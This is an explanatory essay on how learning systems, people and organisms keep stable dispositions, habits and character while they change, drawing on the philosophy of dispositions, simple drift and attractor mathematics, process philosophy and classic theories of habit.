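# How a system that keeps changing can have stable habits, goals and character

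## What does it mean for a disposition to stay the same while the system changes?

Some people stay honest all their lives. For example, a bookkeeper named Ruth hands back the extra money when a bank teller miscounts, both at twenty and at seventy. In between, she learns a trade, forgets most of her schooling, changes her mind about politics, and learns a lot about how people cheat. Each of these changes alters her, including her brain. Yet her friends say her honesty has not changed, and they seem to be right.

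It is hard to say what they are right about, because what Ruth does at any moment depends on what she is like at that moment, and learning keeps changing what she is like. What stayed the same, and why did it stay when so much else changed? The question arises for anything that learns, whether a person, an animal or a computer program that adjusts itself to its data. Philosophers have worked on what stays the same mostly through examples about glass and electrical wire. The mathematics of systems that change over time is more help in explaining why it stays.

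### The basic terms

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. Ruth's state includes her memories, her mood, how tired she is and the wiring of her brain. A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise, so Ruth is honest even while she sleeps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), philosophers have long found dispositions odd because two things that have behaved identically can still differ in what they would do, and therefore in their dispositions.

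A *habit* is a disposition that an agent acquires and strengthens by repeating the behaviour it produces. Ruth adds every column twice because she has done so thousands of times. A *goal* is what an agent's choices tend to bring about across varied circumstances. If Ruth wants her firm to survive, she may cut costs one year and borrow the next, both for the same goal. In formal models, a *utility function* gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the goal is whatever the function ranks highest. A *commitment* is a decision that the agent treats as settled, so she does not reopen it whenever her preferences shift. Ruth decided years ago never to keep books for relatives, and she doesn't reconsider each time a cousin asks. *Character* is the whole pattern of an agent's lasting dispositions, including her values.

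Honesty is a part of character that covers more kinds of behavior than the habit of adding columns twice. It includes returning money, admitting mistakes and refusing to sign a false invoice. Philosophers call a disposition "multi-track" when it pairs many triggers with many responses. Over fifty years Ruth might lose one track and keep the others, and then it would be misleading to answer "is she still honest?" with a plain yes or no. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed an account that allows for degrees. A thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the trigger occurs, and it has more of the disposition if the proportion is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are infinitely many such cases and nobody has a clear way to measure proportions among them. The proposal still seems about right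 as a rough guide to what "more honest" means.

### One disposition, many states

When someone strikes a fragile glass and it breaks, some property of the glass causes the break together with the blow. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this property the "causal basis" of the disposition, which is the standard term, and notes that different fragile things may have different bases. One thing may be fragile because its atoms sit in an irregular structure, another because the bonds between its molecules are weak. Since different states can underlie the same disposition, a thing could change from one such state to another and remain fragile throughout.

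Lewis considered an extreme case, in which a glass's fragility has basis B1 and a blow would instantly replace B1 with a different basis, B2. The glass would break if struck, like any fragile glass. But Lewis held that its breaking would not be an exercise of the fragility it had before the blow, because by the time it broke, the glass would "be fragile in a different way".

Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition survives when its causal basis is swapped or a new disposition replaces it. D. M. Armstrong identified a disposition with its causal basis, which implies that a new basis brings a new disposition. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson instead took a disposition to be the more abstract property of having some suitable basis, which survives the swap. One objection to their view is that if the basis fully causes the glass to break, the abstract property seems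 to have nothing left to cause. Lewis thought he could answer this objection, using metaphysics he admitted was contentious. He wrote that he would side with Prior if forced to choose, but he framed his own theory so that it didn't depend on the choice.

Perhaps Ruth's honesty at twenty rested on fear of her father, and at seventy it rests on concern for the people who rely on her books. Armstrong would count two dispositions and Prior one. Prior's count suits the subject better, because learning usually changes a disposition's basis at least slightly. If every such change produced a new disposition, almost none of a learner's dispositions would last a week.

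Armstrong's way of counting does capture a difference that Prior's misses, though, which a toy device can illustrate. The device multiplies whatever number it receives by p, then multiplies the result by q, so only the product of p and q affects its output. It returns six times its input whether p = 2 and q = 3 or p = 1 and q = 6. Its p and q could keep changing forever, and as long as their product stayed 6, nobody watching the output would notice. But if the same "lesson" adds 1 to p in both versions, the first then multiplies by 3 × 3 = 9 and the second by 2 × 6 = 12, though no test of their responses before the lesson could have told them apart. Likewise, honesty that rests on fear of a father and honesty that rests on concern for clients may produce the same conduct for years, then diverge when the father dies.

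### Why learners are a hard case

Most philosophers think C. B. Martin refuted the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, on which a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a trigger if, and only if, it would respond that way were the trigger to occur. He published his counterexample in 1994, after it had circulated by word of mouth for years. A live wire is one that tends to conduct current when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, yet it would not conduct if something did. If the machine instead made a dead wire live when a conductor approached, the wire would conduct if touched, although it is not live now.

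A disposition is *finkish* if its trigger would remove it before it could produce its response. Lewis pointed out that this can happen by ordinary means when a response takes time to build up, such as through the accumulation of electric charge, tiny cracks or vexation. If the disposition disappears part-way through, the response never comes. For example, an ordinary circuit-breaker cuts the current before it can electrocute anyone.

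Lewis repaired the analysis by asking what a thing would do if it kept the internal property underlying its disposition. On his account, a thing has a disposition at a given time if it has an internal property at that time that would, together with the trigger, cause the response if the trigger occurred and the thing kept the property long enough. He added that this property must be everything the thing itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise, a glass that had half of what fragility requires, and would gain the other half when struck, would already count as fragile.

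Unlike the wire, a learner can change without a machine attached to it. It has *plasticity*, the capacity to be lastingly changed by what happens to it, and exercising a disposition is one of the things that can change it. For example, a boy owns up to breaking a window and gets a beating for it. He gave the honest answer, so on both the simple analysis and Lewis's he was honest at that moment. The next day he lies. His honesty was not strictly finkish, because it lasted long enough for him to give the honest answer, but exercising it destroyed it. A strictly finkish case would be a clerk who decides to report a colleague's thefts, spends a month gathering evidence, grows fond of the colleague during that month, and never files the report.

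Both analyses give the conditions for having a disposition at time *t*, and the boy met those conditions at *t*. For a disposition to last, the system must have some suitable basis for it at every moment of the period, and each exercise of the disposition must leave the system with such a basis. The second requirement concerns how the system changes, and theories developed for examples like glass and wire were never meant to provide it.

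Whether something has a disposition may depend on whether the interference comes from inside or outside it. In Lewis's best-known example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass is a perfect duplicate of others from the same production line, so Lewis concluded that it is just as fragile as they are, and that the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer. In a learner, the interference comes from within the system, and philosophers disagree about whether a disposition can coexist with internal interference. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) argues that it cannot in at least one central case, that of a person following a rule such as the rule for addition. People make mistakes, so one popular explanation of what makes it true that a person follows a rule is that she has the right disposition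 and something else in her interferes with it. On the paper's account, some of this interference is both internal and more or less permanent, so she has no straightforward disposition to follow the rule at all. Lewis's analysis, by contrast, allows one thing to have both a disposition to break when struck and a disposition not to at the same time. Several philosophers have since criticized the view that internal interference rules a disposition out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an unpublished manuscript by Bird himself among the criticisms.

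Suppose that some fixed trait of Ruth's would remove her honesty if anyone ever offered her a million. On Handfield and Bird's reasoning, she is not straightforwardly honest about large sums. Lewis could say that she is, but that her honesty is finkish, meaning that it would disappear when tested, and that she also has a contrary disposition. Anyone deciding whether to trust her with a million needs to know about the trait, but doesn't need to settle which description is right. The argument doesn't show that plasticity by itself cancels dispositions, because most learning comes after the response and doesn't interfere with it. Learning threatens a learner's dispositions mainly by changing how the learner will respond next time.

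### Three tests of sameness

We naturally judge whether Ruth is still honest by what she does. On a *behaviour test*, a disposition has stayed the same if the agent acts alike in like circumstances. This is the easiest test to apply, but it can miss a disposition that is present or suggest one that is absent. A fragile glass in thick packing does not break when it falls, because the packing masks its fragility without removing it. Similarly, Ruth may still be honest but sign a false invoice because a high fever keeps her from taking it in. A clerk, on the other hand, may return every penny only because there is a camera over the till. Lewis gave the similar example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to cross because he has a very big brother. Lewis argued that the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Likewise, the camera explains the clerk's good conduct more than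 the clerk's own character does.

Some philosophers deny that dispositions must be internal in this way. A key can lose its power to open a certain front door because someone changes the lock, and Jennifer McKitrick has argued that vulnerability and visibility also depend partly on a thing's surroundings. On either view, a change in behaviour doesn't show whether the agent changed or only her circumstances did.

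A single lapse is weak evidence that a disposition has changed. Alan Hájek (2016), in *Minkish dispositions*, points out that a thing can have a disposition even though it *might* not display it when the trigger comes, and he regards such cases as entirely familiar. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions discusses a related idea from Michael Fara, who explained dispositions through "habituals", statements such as "John walks to school" that remain true even if John sometimes drives. His critics replied that nobody can say which exceptions are harmless without making the theory empty or circular. For learners, it is also hard to say what counts as "like circumstances". If a swindler makes Ruth the same offer twice, she recognises it the second time, so for her the circumstances are no longer alike.

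A *recovery test* examines how a system behaves after a *perturbation*, a disturbance that pushes it away from its current state or pattern. Suppose Ruth spends a year under a crooked employer and starts padding expenses like everyone else in the office. If she stops within months of leaving, her honesty has survived in a sense that the behaviour test, applied during that year, would not have detected. The recovery test can also distinguish between two people whose records look identical when one has resisted pressure and the other has never faced any.

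Under an *endorsement test*, stability depends on whether the agent wants to stay as she is. The test makes sense only for agents that have some view of their own dispositions, and its result can differ from what their conduct shows. An irritable man may wish for decades to be rid of his temper, yet find that it returns after every course of therapy. Someone else may sincerely want to stay honest while becoming less so. The wish can also change along with the conduct, so that a person who becomes corrupt in small steps is content with herself at each one. Endorsement may still help to keep a disposition stable, since an agent that wants to keep its present goals can take steps to do so. Whether a rational agent would take those steps is the question of *goal preservation*, which needs a separate argument. A wish to stay the same is not always necessary for stability, as some habits seem to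 maintain the conditions they depend on.

### Drift and pull-back

The recovery test is the one that mathematics can make precise. Let the number x stand for how far Ruth's standards have moved from where they began, so that x starts at 0. At each step experience gives x a random nudge:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

The nudges are independent, with average 0 and variance 1, so a typical nudge has a size of about 1. The number a sets how much of the existing displacement carries over to the next step.

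If a = 1, all of x carries over from each step to the next, so after t steps x is the sum of t nudges. The variances of independent nudges add, so the variance of x is t, and its typical distance from the start (the square root of the variance) is √t. After 100 steps that distance is 10 rather than 100, because many of the nudges cancel, but it grows without limit. This is *drift*, change that accumulates over time with nothing to reverse it.

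If a = 0.9, a tenth of the displacement disappears at every step. A variance of v becomes 0.81v + 1 at the next step, so it stops growing when v = 0.81v + 1, or v = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3. The typical distance levels off at the square root of that, about 2.3.

| Steps | Typical distance, a = 1 | Typical distance, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 2.3 |

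The nudges are the same in both columns. With a = 0.9, the system never stops changing and x is hardly ever exactly 0, but a shock that moves x by 10 shrinks to about 3.5 after ten steps, leaving aside the fresh noise. With a = 1, the whole shock remains. The table also shows that after ten steps x is typically 3.2 from its start with a = 1 and 2.2 with a = 0.9, so an observer who saw only one short run could easily mistake one system for the other.

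An *attractor* is a state or cycle that a system returns to after small perturbations. With a = 0.9 and the noise switched off, x shrinks towards 0 from any starting point, so 0 is an attractor. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system moves to it, and here the basin is the whole number line. Few real systems return to the same state from every starting point. If we change the rule so that values up to 8 still shrink towards 0 but values above 8 move a tenth of the way to 20 at each step, there are two attractors, each with its own basin, and the border lies at 8. With ordinary noise, an x that starts near 0 will stay there for a very long time, but one large shock or an unlucky run of small ones can carry it over the border. It then hovers around 20 and recovers from small disturbances there just as reliably. An observer who first applies the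 recovery test after this shift will find a stable character that differs from the one Ruth started with.

The example treats a, the strength of the pull-back, as constant. In a learner, experience may change a too, in which case a is part of the state and can drift like any other part. The equation doesn't specify what mechanism could keep a stable.

Anyone who predicts what an adaptive agent will pursue later has to assume that something in it persists. If a family asks Ruth to manage a trust for the next twenty years, for most of that time they will be dealing with a Ruth who has changed since they chose her. Her clean record supports their choice only if they also have reason to believe that her honesty tends to recover when events weaken it, and that future events won't weaken it beyond the point where it can recover.

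## How can lasting form exist in a world of process?

Ruth's honesty is one example of a much more common pattern. A candle flame, a waterfall and a living body all keep a recognisable form while the material in them comes and goes. Philosophers have tried to understand such cases from two opposite starting points.

Substance metaphysicians take enduring things as basic and treat change as something that happens to them. When a blue cup fades, for example, they say that the same cup has lost one colour and gained another. Process philosophers take change as basic, so they have to explain how anything endures. Johanna Seibt's *Process Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that they accept that some things are stable, but regard this stability as the regular behaviour of organised processes that keep interacting.

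The starting point affects where people look for causes. If Ruth's honesty is like a dent in a pan, it will stay until something removes it, and only its loss would need explaining. If it is like a flame, it will go out unless something feeds it, so we also need to explain why it lasted fifty years. An explanation can easily just restate that something lasts, as in "the whirlpool lasts because its pattern continues". Someone who has found a real cause should be able to say what would destroy the form and how it would respond to a slight disturbance.

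### Heraclitus and Bergson

Heraclitus of Ephesus, a Greek thinker of the sixth century BC, has a reputation for teaching that everything changes at every instant. Seibt thinks this reputation comes mainly from Plato, Aristotle and other early commentators. In his surviving fragments, change happens within measures and limits. Seibt reads the "same rivers" in one fragment as the regular flow patterns of "different and different waters". Another fragment is about the bow and the lyre, which stay still because opposite forces in them pull equally hard.

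The bow is a good example of a cause of stability. If someone cuts the string, the bow loses its shape, and if someone plucks the string, it springs back. The river's stability is harder to explain. Its regular flow can't be the reason it lasted, because regular flow is what we mean by the river lasting. The reason has to include the slope, the rain upstream and the bed, which channels the water and changes far more slowly than the water does. The river cuts the bed, so the bed isn't permanent either, but something can hold a form steady for a day even if it changes over a thousand years.

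The French philosopher Henri Bergson argued in *Creative Evolution* (1907) that much of the stability we see comes from the way we look. A patch of colour seems to stay the same for a moment, but that moment may contain trillions of oscillations, and the colour's permanence consists in their repetition. Perception condenses them into a single quality. We then treat a body as having a fixed form until its changes become too large to ignore, although "form is only a snapshot view of a transition". When successive snapshots differ little, we take them as variations on one average image, and we mean this average when we speak of the thing itself. Bergson compared the intellect to a film projector, which turns still photographs of a marching regiment into a moving picture by adding the same mechanical motion to all of them. He denied that there is any underlying thing that changes.

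Bergson thought we see the world as fixed because we need to act in it. As George Herbert Mead explained in *Movements of Thought in the Nineteenth Century*, we treat the ground as fixed because we have to walk on it. Some things look fixed because they move too little to matter to us. Others, like the earth as it orbits the sun, look fixed because everything around them moves with them.

This plausibly explains why we overlook change, but not why some things change so little that we can overlook it. If someone photographs a cliff and a cloud once a minute for an hour with the same camera, the pictures of the cliff will average into a sharp image and those of the cloud into a blur. Bergson's remark about repeated oscillations does concern the world as well as the observer, but in that passage he doesn't ask why they repeat instead of dying out. His account is still a useful warning about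 character. Ruth's friends may call her honest because they have averaged her varying behavior over time, and the average could hide a slow trend.

### Whitehead and Simondon

Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician who turned to philosophy, did offer a reason for the repetition. In his system the basic units of reality are very brief events, which he called "actual occasions". Each takes in information from earlier events, combines it into something new, and then becomes material for later ones. An enduring object, such as a stone, is a series of these events in which each one inherits a shared pattern from the last. According to Whitehead, in *Modes of Thought*, when the earlier events largely agree with one another, the new event tends to pass their agreement on. He thought this was the basis of all large-scale persistence, including that of the laws of nature, which he expected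 to change if the patterns beneath them decayed. (Charles Peirce had already suggested that the laws of nature are habits that nature acquired.)

Inheritance could cause a pattern to persist, since the series would end if an event failed to take up the pattern. But inheritance doesn't correct errors. If each event has a 1% chance of miscopying the pattern, the pattern has about a 37% chance of still being intact after 100 events, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 1,000. This resembles the drift in the last section, where nothing reversed the effect of a nudge.

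Whitehead's remark about agreement suggests a remedy, though he gave no rule like the following. Suppose each event draws on three earlier events and adopts whatever at least two of them share. If each earlier event independently has a 1% chance of carrying an error, the new event adopts an error at most about 3 times in 10,000. A pattern can therefore last much longer if it exists in several copies that correct each other. But the correction comes from the rule for combining copies, and a theory in which each event only inherits from the one before it has no such rule.

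Whitehead's series also needs a pattern to start from. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, in his 1958 doctoral thesis, was more concerned with how an individual form first arises, and his main physical example was a crystal. A reusable hand warmer shows the process. The pouch contains a salt solution that can stay liquid for months below the temperature at which it would normally crystallise. Flexing a small metal disc in the pouch makes the first crystals form, and within seconds the whole pouch turns solid and gives off heat.

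The liquid was *metastable*: it could survive small disturbances, but the right disturbance would make it settle into a more stable state. In the terms of the last section, it was in one basin of attraction, with a deeper one nearby. The crystal's form came from the energy stored in the liquid and from a seed, and each layer gave the next a surface to grow on. Simondon stressed that this form didn't exist in advance, unlike a mould, which exists before the brick.

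The crystal in Simondon's example lasts because turning it back into liquid takes more energy than its surroundings supply at room temperature, though boiling the pouch will do it. But a crystal keeps its form largely by ceasing to change, which a learner can't do. As Simondon noted, a crystal grows only at its outer surface and uses up the tension that produced it, while a living thing stays metastable and goes on forming itself throughout its interior. The crystal is therefore a good model of how a form starts and gets locked in, but it doesn't explain well how Ruth stays honest while she learns a trade.

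### Dynamic sameness

In an earlier edition of her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Seibt used the phrase "dynamic sameness" for the idea, shared by process philosophers, that a thing can stay the same without any unchanging part that makes it so. She draws on Aristotle's distinction between activities that are incomplete until they end and activities that are complete at every moment. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, but someone who is seeing has already seen. If Ruth watches the sea for an hour, her watching lasts because she keeps doing it, and she is doing the same thing at the end as at the start even though the light, the waves and the activity in her brain have all changed.

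Seibt held that we know this kind of sameness from our own experience. When we attend to ourselves, we notice patterns in what we do and undergo, such as talents, habits and inclinations. She wrote that the self we experience as staying the same is an ongoing "operation" that unifies these patterns. She contrasted this with the view that a person is a sequence of momentary states of consciousness. On her account, the minutes of a life belong together as the minutes of a single journey do. A person's experiences and actions make up the whole person, who in turn affects which experiences and actions come next.

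This last claim does include a cause. Ruth looks for work at firms that keep clean books, and her friends don't bring her their schemes, so most of what happens to her suits an honest bookkeeper. If a court or a war took these choices away, her honesty would lose some of its support. The appeal to experience is weaker evidence, because someone whose character had changed completely in small steps might feel just as continuous as Ruth does.

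Seibt has also described persistence in more technical terms. According to *Between Substances and Processes*, by Flores Valdivia, Nuño de la Rosa García and Triviño Alonso, she identifies a process partly by the path it follows through its possible states and the attractor towards which it tends. Anne Sophie Meincke adds that this path stabilises itself through interactions inside and outside the process. When we call a state an attractor, we predict that the process will tend to return to it after a disturbance, but we don't explain why. For example, if we call the bottom of a bowl an attractor for a marble, we predict that the marble will roll back when pushed, but we have to refer to gravity and the shape of the bowl to explain its return.

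### Organisms as processes

Process philosophers take their best examples from biology. A statue lasts by keeping its matter, but an animal that stopped exchanging matter with its surroundings would soon die. In *A Manifesto for a Processual Philosophy of Biology*, Dupré and Nicholson (2018) argue that living things are processes for this sort of reason, and that what we call things are abstractions from fairly stable processes. Their three main scientific motives are that organisms constantly replace their material, go through life cycles, and depend on other organisms. They find an early version of this view in the physiologist John Scott Haldane, who wrote in 1917 that the structure of organisms is "nothing but the appearance taken by this flow of material through them".

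They describe molecules, cells, organs, organisms and populations as a hierarchy of processes that other processes actively maintain, each on its own timescale. For example, a liver is made of liver cells and needs them to work. The liver helps to keep the organism alive, and the organism provides the conditions the liver needs. The cells also depend on the liver, since they can't survive outside one except in a very specialised laboratory. This is a causal claim, which can be tested by trying to keep liver cells alive in a dish. This mutual dependence also explains how form can last while matter is replaced, because the parts support each other through their activity, which new material can continue.

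Mutual dependence is not enough to make a system stable, and parts that depend on each other can also fail together. Suppose a liver's weekly work is proportional to its number of cells and determines how many cells survive into the next week. If each week's cells do just enough work to support the same number the next week, the number holds steady. But if an illness then kills a fifth of the cells, the rest can support only their own number, and the liver stays at 80% for good. If each week's cells can support only 99% of their number, about 59% remain after a year.

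A real liver does better because its cells multiply faster when there are too few of them. Surgeons can remove more than half of a healthy human liver, and the rest will grow back to roughly the original size. Haldane saw the importance of this kind of response. He was impressed by the "delicate regulation" that organisms maintain for years while their environment and tissues change. The biological account explains stability best when it includes regulation as well as turnover and mutual support. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later called the way a living system produces the parts that produce it *autopoiesis*.

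### What is it that changes?

Substance philosophers object that change needs a subject. When a storm weakens, something that was strong becomes weak. If there was only a strong event followed by a weak event, nothing weakened.

This objection is strongest against *perdurantism*, the theory that a persisting thing is made of temporal parts, as a road is made of stretches. In 1929 the organicist biologist Joseph Woodger wrote that yesterday's dog and today's dog are different temporal parts of the same dog, just as its head and tail are different spatial parts. Flores Valdivia and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a candle. One temporal part is tall and unlit, another is lit and half melted, and a third is a burnt-out stub, but none of these parts ever gets shorter. Seibt and Meincke raise the same objection, although they are process philosophers.

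Perdurantists reply that the stages belong to one process when the right causal or functional connections link them, a relation called *genidentity*. Alexandre Guay and Thomas Pradeu, for instance, use the activity of the immune system to determine which stages belong to one organism. We can trace these connections only after they have occurred, so on this view we can establish the identity of a process only by looking back. That may be enough for a historian, but it doesn't help the family choosing Ruth as a trustee, who have to predict her later stages.

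Seibt, Meincke and others prefer to say that a process endures, meaning that all of it is present at each moment it exists. On this view, a hurricane is itself the thing that grows and weakens, and it lasts as long as its core pattern of heat and moving air does. This answers the question of what changes, and it also brings the process close to what many people would call a substance.

The resemblance is closer still because many defenders of substances don't think of them as inert. Aristotle held that a natural thing persists by actively exercising its capacities, against the tendency of its elements to move towards places of their own. His modern followers accept that an animal needs cells, though not any particular ones. Wiggins (2016), in *Activity, Process, Continuant, Substance, Organism*, defends the view that the world contains processes, activities and events as well as *continuants*,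 or things that persist through change. He was responding to the charge that philosophers of substance can't explain how processes maintain the appearance of stability in something that is really "only a temporary eddy in a flux of change". As Flores Valdivia and colleagues report his view, a living being remains the same being through sustained life activities such as metabolism. Wiggins and Dupré could therefore agree about all the causes that keep a liver going and still disagree about whether the liver is a thing.

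Processes often have vaguer boundaries than substances, and some, like the global carbon cycle, have no single location. But the disagreement about what is most basic seems to make little difference to predictions about Ruth, as long as both sides accept that something must maintain her lasting traits.

### Is it the same pattern?

A second objection is that process philosophers can't say what "the same pattern" is without relying on enduring things. P. F. Strawson gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1959. He held that people can talk about particular items only if they can tell them apart and recognise them again, which requires a shared framework of places and times. He thought only material bodies were varied, stable and lasting enough to provide that framework, and concluded that they are basic.

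Seibt replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that fires, tornadoes and waterfalls also have locations and last for a while. We can tell one trickle from another, and notice when a trickle stops for a minute and comes back. Even if we needed bodies to find our way about, she adds, a body might itself be a bundle of activities. Strawson could answer that we recognise the returning trickle by the rock it runs down, but the rock is wearing away too, only more slowly. To keep track of something that changes, we seem to need something that changes more slowly, and nothing in Strawson's argument requires it to be changeless.

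Austin (2020), in *Organisms, activity, and being*, raises a similar doubt about the process view of organisms. As he describes it, the view holds that an organism has no privileged properties that it could not lose, and that its identity depends on the succession of relations through which it persists. He argues that the view's defenders lack the concepts to answer their own question about what an organism is. Other critics object that the criteria of identity process philosophers do offer closely resemble the old ones. Flores Valdivia and colleagues accept much of the resemblance but think that identifying a process by its trajectory is a real addition.

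Any appeal to patterns has to settle how strictly to describe them, and trajectories help with this. Almost any two stages share a pattern if the description is loose enough, while nobody keeps a pattern overnight if it is too strict. Under a loose description, for example, Ruth the honest bookkeeper and a Ruth who had turned embezzler would share the pattern of keeping careful accounts. An attractor makes the choice less arbitrary, because an observer can disturb the system and see which pattern comes back.

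The observer still has to decide what to measure. Whitehead pointed out that a man of thirty counts as the same person as the baby he once was for the purpose of inheriting a house, but that the differences matter more for navigating a yacht. He concluded that identity over time is always partial and holds for certain purposes.

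## How does a repeated act become a habit?

In her first week as a bookkeeper, Ruth added every column twice because her supervisor told her to, and she had to remind herself each time. Thirty years later she does it while thinking about lunch. Each repetition changed her slightly in a way that made the next more likely. A habit seems to get steadier because of the changes the behaviour causes, unlike a river, which keeps its form because its bed changes slowly.

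The classic writers on habit disagreed about what can acquire habits. William James saw habit even in a folded sheet of paper, and Charles Peirce thought that the laws of physics began as habits. Félix Ravaisson, a French philosopher who wrote fifty years before them, thought that only living things could acquire habits.

### Ravaisson's double law

Ravaisson, in *De l'habitude* (1838), defined a habit as a disposition towards a certain change, produced by that same change lasting or recurring. He pointed out that throwing an object a hundred times in the same direction makes it no readier to fly that way. Living things do become readier, but only for some changes. What a living thing merely undergoes affects it less each time, while what it does itself becomes easier and more frequent. Piazza (2025) notes in *Rethinking the Double Law of Habit with Maine de Biran* that Ravaisson was the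 first to call this the "double law of habit", although the law was already well known.

Someone who drinks spirits for pleasure, for example, tastes less and less, while someone who drinks to study flavours tastes finer and finer differences, even if both drink the same liquid. The outcome depends on whether the drinker only receives the sensation or also does something with it, such as comparing it with another.

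Ravaisson thought the rest was explained by one further fact, that a sensation turns into a need as it fades. A child who falls asleep to rocking or a steady noise wakes when it stops. If the child had simply stopped registering the noise, its end should have made no difference. Ravaisson inferred that the senses had developed their own activity to match the noise, which both dulled the sensation and made the child need it. In the same way, as a movement takes less effort, it becomes an inclination that no longer requires a decision, and sometimes it ends as a tic. He thought feelings followed the same course. Lyceum Institute's *Ravaisson on the Formation of Second Nature* (2023) quotes a passage in which repetition turns "the very feeling that it destroys" into a need. Ruth may no longer feel any satisfaction when her columns agree, but still be uneasy all evening if she leaves one unchecked.

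Ravaisson rejected two simpler explanations of habit because he thought neither could explain why we come to need a sensation as it fades. A physical change in the organs might make sensations weaker and movements easier, but he thought it couldn't produce a craving. He also ruled out attention, since if we stopped noticing something because we were tired of it, we wouldn't miss it when it was gone. He concluded that habit comes from a "spontaneity" that is neither mechanical nor deliberate.

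His case against a physical explanation now looks weak. When someone takes an opioid regularly, the body adjusts in ways that counteract the drug. These adjustments weaken the drug's effect while it is present and cause withdrawal when it is absent, so the same physical changes produce both the dulling and the need.

### James on plasticity

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James treated habit first as a matter of physics. He borrowed examples from the French writer Léon Dumont: a worn coat fits better than a new one, and water follows the channel it has already cut.

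James traced habits to plasticity, which he defined as having a structure weak enough to yield to an influence but "strong enough not to yield ...". The resistance that slows a change down later protects the result. A leather shoe, for example, takes weeks to mould to a foot but then keeps that shape overnight, whereas water takes the shape of a jug immediately and loses it when poured out.

James supposed that a nerve current wears a path in the brain, making the next current more likely to go the same way. Researchers have since built a simulated robot that forms habits on a similar principle. James admitted that his explanation of how a path first forms, which relied on accidents, was "vague to the last degree". He suggested that when something blocks a current's usual route, the current takes a new one, which becomes the usual route if this happens often enough.

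James argued that the body's constant replacement of its material tends to fix these paths rather than wipe them out. He was following the physiologist William Carpenter, who held that the body rebuilds nervous tissue in the form that use has given it, just as it maintains a scar. James had noticed that he could often play a new tune better after a day or two of rest, and he cited a German author's remark that we learn to swim in winter and to skate in summer. If Carpenter was right, the turnover of matter that process philosophers emphasise helps keep a habit going.

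But, as with Whitehead's events, copying doesn't correct errors, so we should expect some loss without practice. The conjuror Robert Houdin reported roughly this. He had taught himself to read a book while juggling four balls. Thirty years later, having hardly touched the balls since, he could still read while juggling three.

James also explained why a habit needs so little attention. A beginner has to choose each movement in a series. After practice, the sensation each movement causes triggers the next, so the person only has to start the series. This frees the mind for other things, but the series can start at the wrong time. James mentioned people who take out their own latchkey at a friend's front door, and very absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner and end up in bed. Such slips suggest that a familiar cue can produce a habitual act that serves none of the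 person's present goals. James thought that in most of us character has "set like plaster" by the age of thirty, a claim psychologists have since tested on personality traits.

### Peirce and Pólya's urn

Peirce, a scientist and philosopher who had been close to James since their youth, gave habit a much larger role than James did. He thought every regularity needs an explanation. One law may explain another, but no particular law can explain why there are laws at all, so his explanation started from chance. In *The Triad in Physics*, a chapter of his unfinished book *A Guess at the Riddle* (1887–88), he guessed that everything has "a greater probability of acting as on a former like occasion than otherwise". This tendency also applies to itself, so it grows stronger, and given endless time even the faintest trace of it would produce almost perfect laws. Some things would happen to acquire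 the habit of persisting, and these are the lasting things we see now, because the others disappeared.

Morris Cohen, who edited Peirce's *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), connected this view with Peirce's work on precise measurement, where better instruments never eliminated small, irregular departures from a law. These departures are weak evidence for the view, since the instruments could be causing them. Peirce accepted that his guess would become a scientific hypothesis only if someone could deduce consequences from it and compare them with observation.

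The idea that an event makes its own recurrence more likely is easier to study in a toy example. Peirce didn't use this one, which is named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this. The chance of drawing red starts at 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if the first draw is red, to 3/4 if the first two are, and to 4/5 if the first three are, because the urn then holds four red balls and one blue.

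Each draw changes the urn's proportions less than it would have earlier. If the urn holds four red balls and one blue, a blue draw lowers the share of red from 80% to 67%. If it holds 4,000 red balls and 1,000 blue, a blue draw lowers the share by less than 0.02 of a percentage point. The share of red therefore settles down, but its final value isn't fixed in advance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so about a tenth of runs end up more than 90% red and another tenth less than 10% red.

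The share is stable even though nothing pulls it back to a set point. If it has settled near 80% and a visitor adds enough red balls to raise it to 85%, it has no tendency to return, because the expected share after the next draw always equals the current share. With four red balls and one blue, for example, the expected share of red is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5.

The nudges in the earlier example of drift stayed the same size, but in the urn they shrink. A draw from n balls adds at most 1/(4(n + 1)²) to the variance of the share of red, and these amounts total less than 0.1 however many draws there are. If Ruth's habit works like this, an early accident, such as which supervisor she had, mattered much more than anything that happens at work now. Ordinary experience will barely shift the habit, but a large enough push would shift it permanently.

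People also forget, which the urn doesn't model. Peirce included forgetting in a card game he invented to show how a nerve cell could acquire a habit. The four suits stand for four possible responses to an irritation, and only the response represented by spades stops it. The player starts with two cards of each suit, shuffles them, and turns cards up until a spade appears. The player then puts these cards back, adds one card of every suit that turned up, and removes one card of every suit that didn't. If a heart and then a spade turn up, the pack becomes three spades, three hearts, one diamond and one club. After thirteen rounds, or when the spare spades run out, the player will generally hold nothing but spades. This is because every round ends with a spade, so spades always gain a card, while the other suits gain one only if they turn up before the spade and otherwise lose one.

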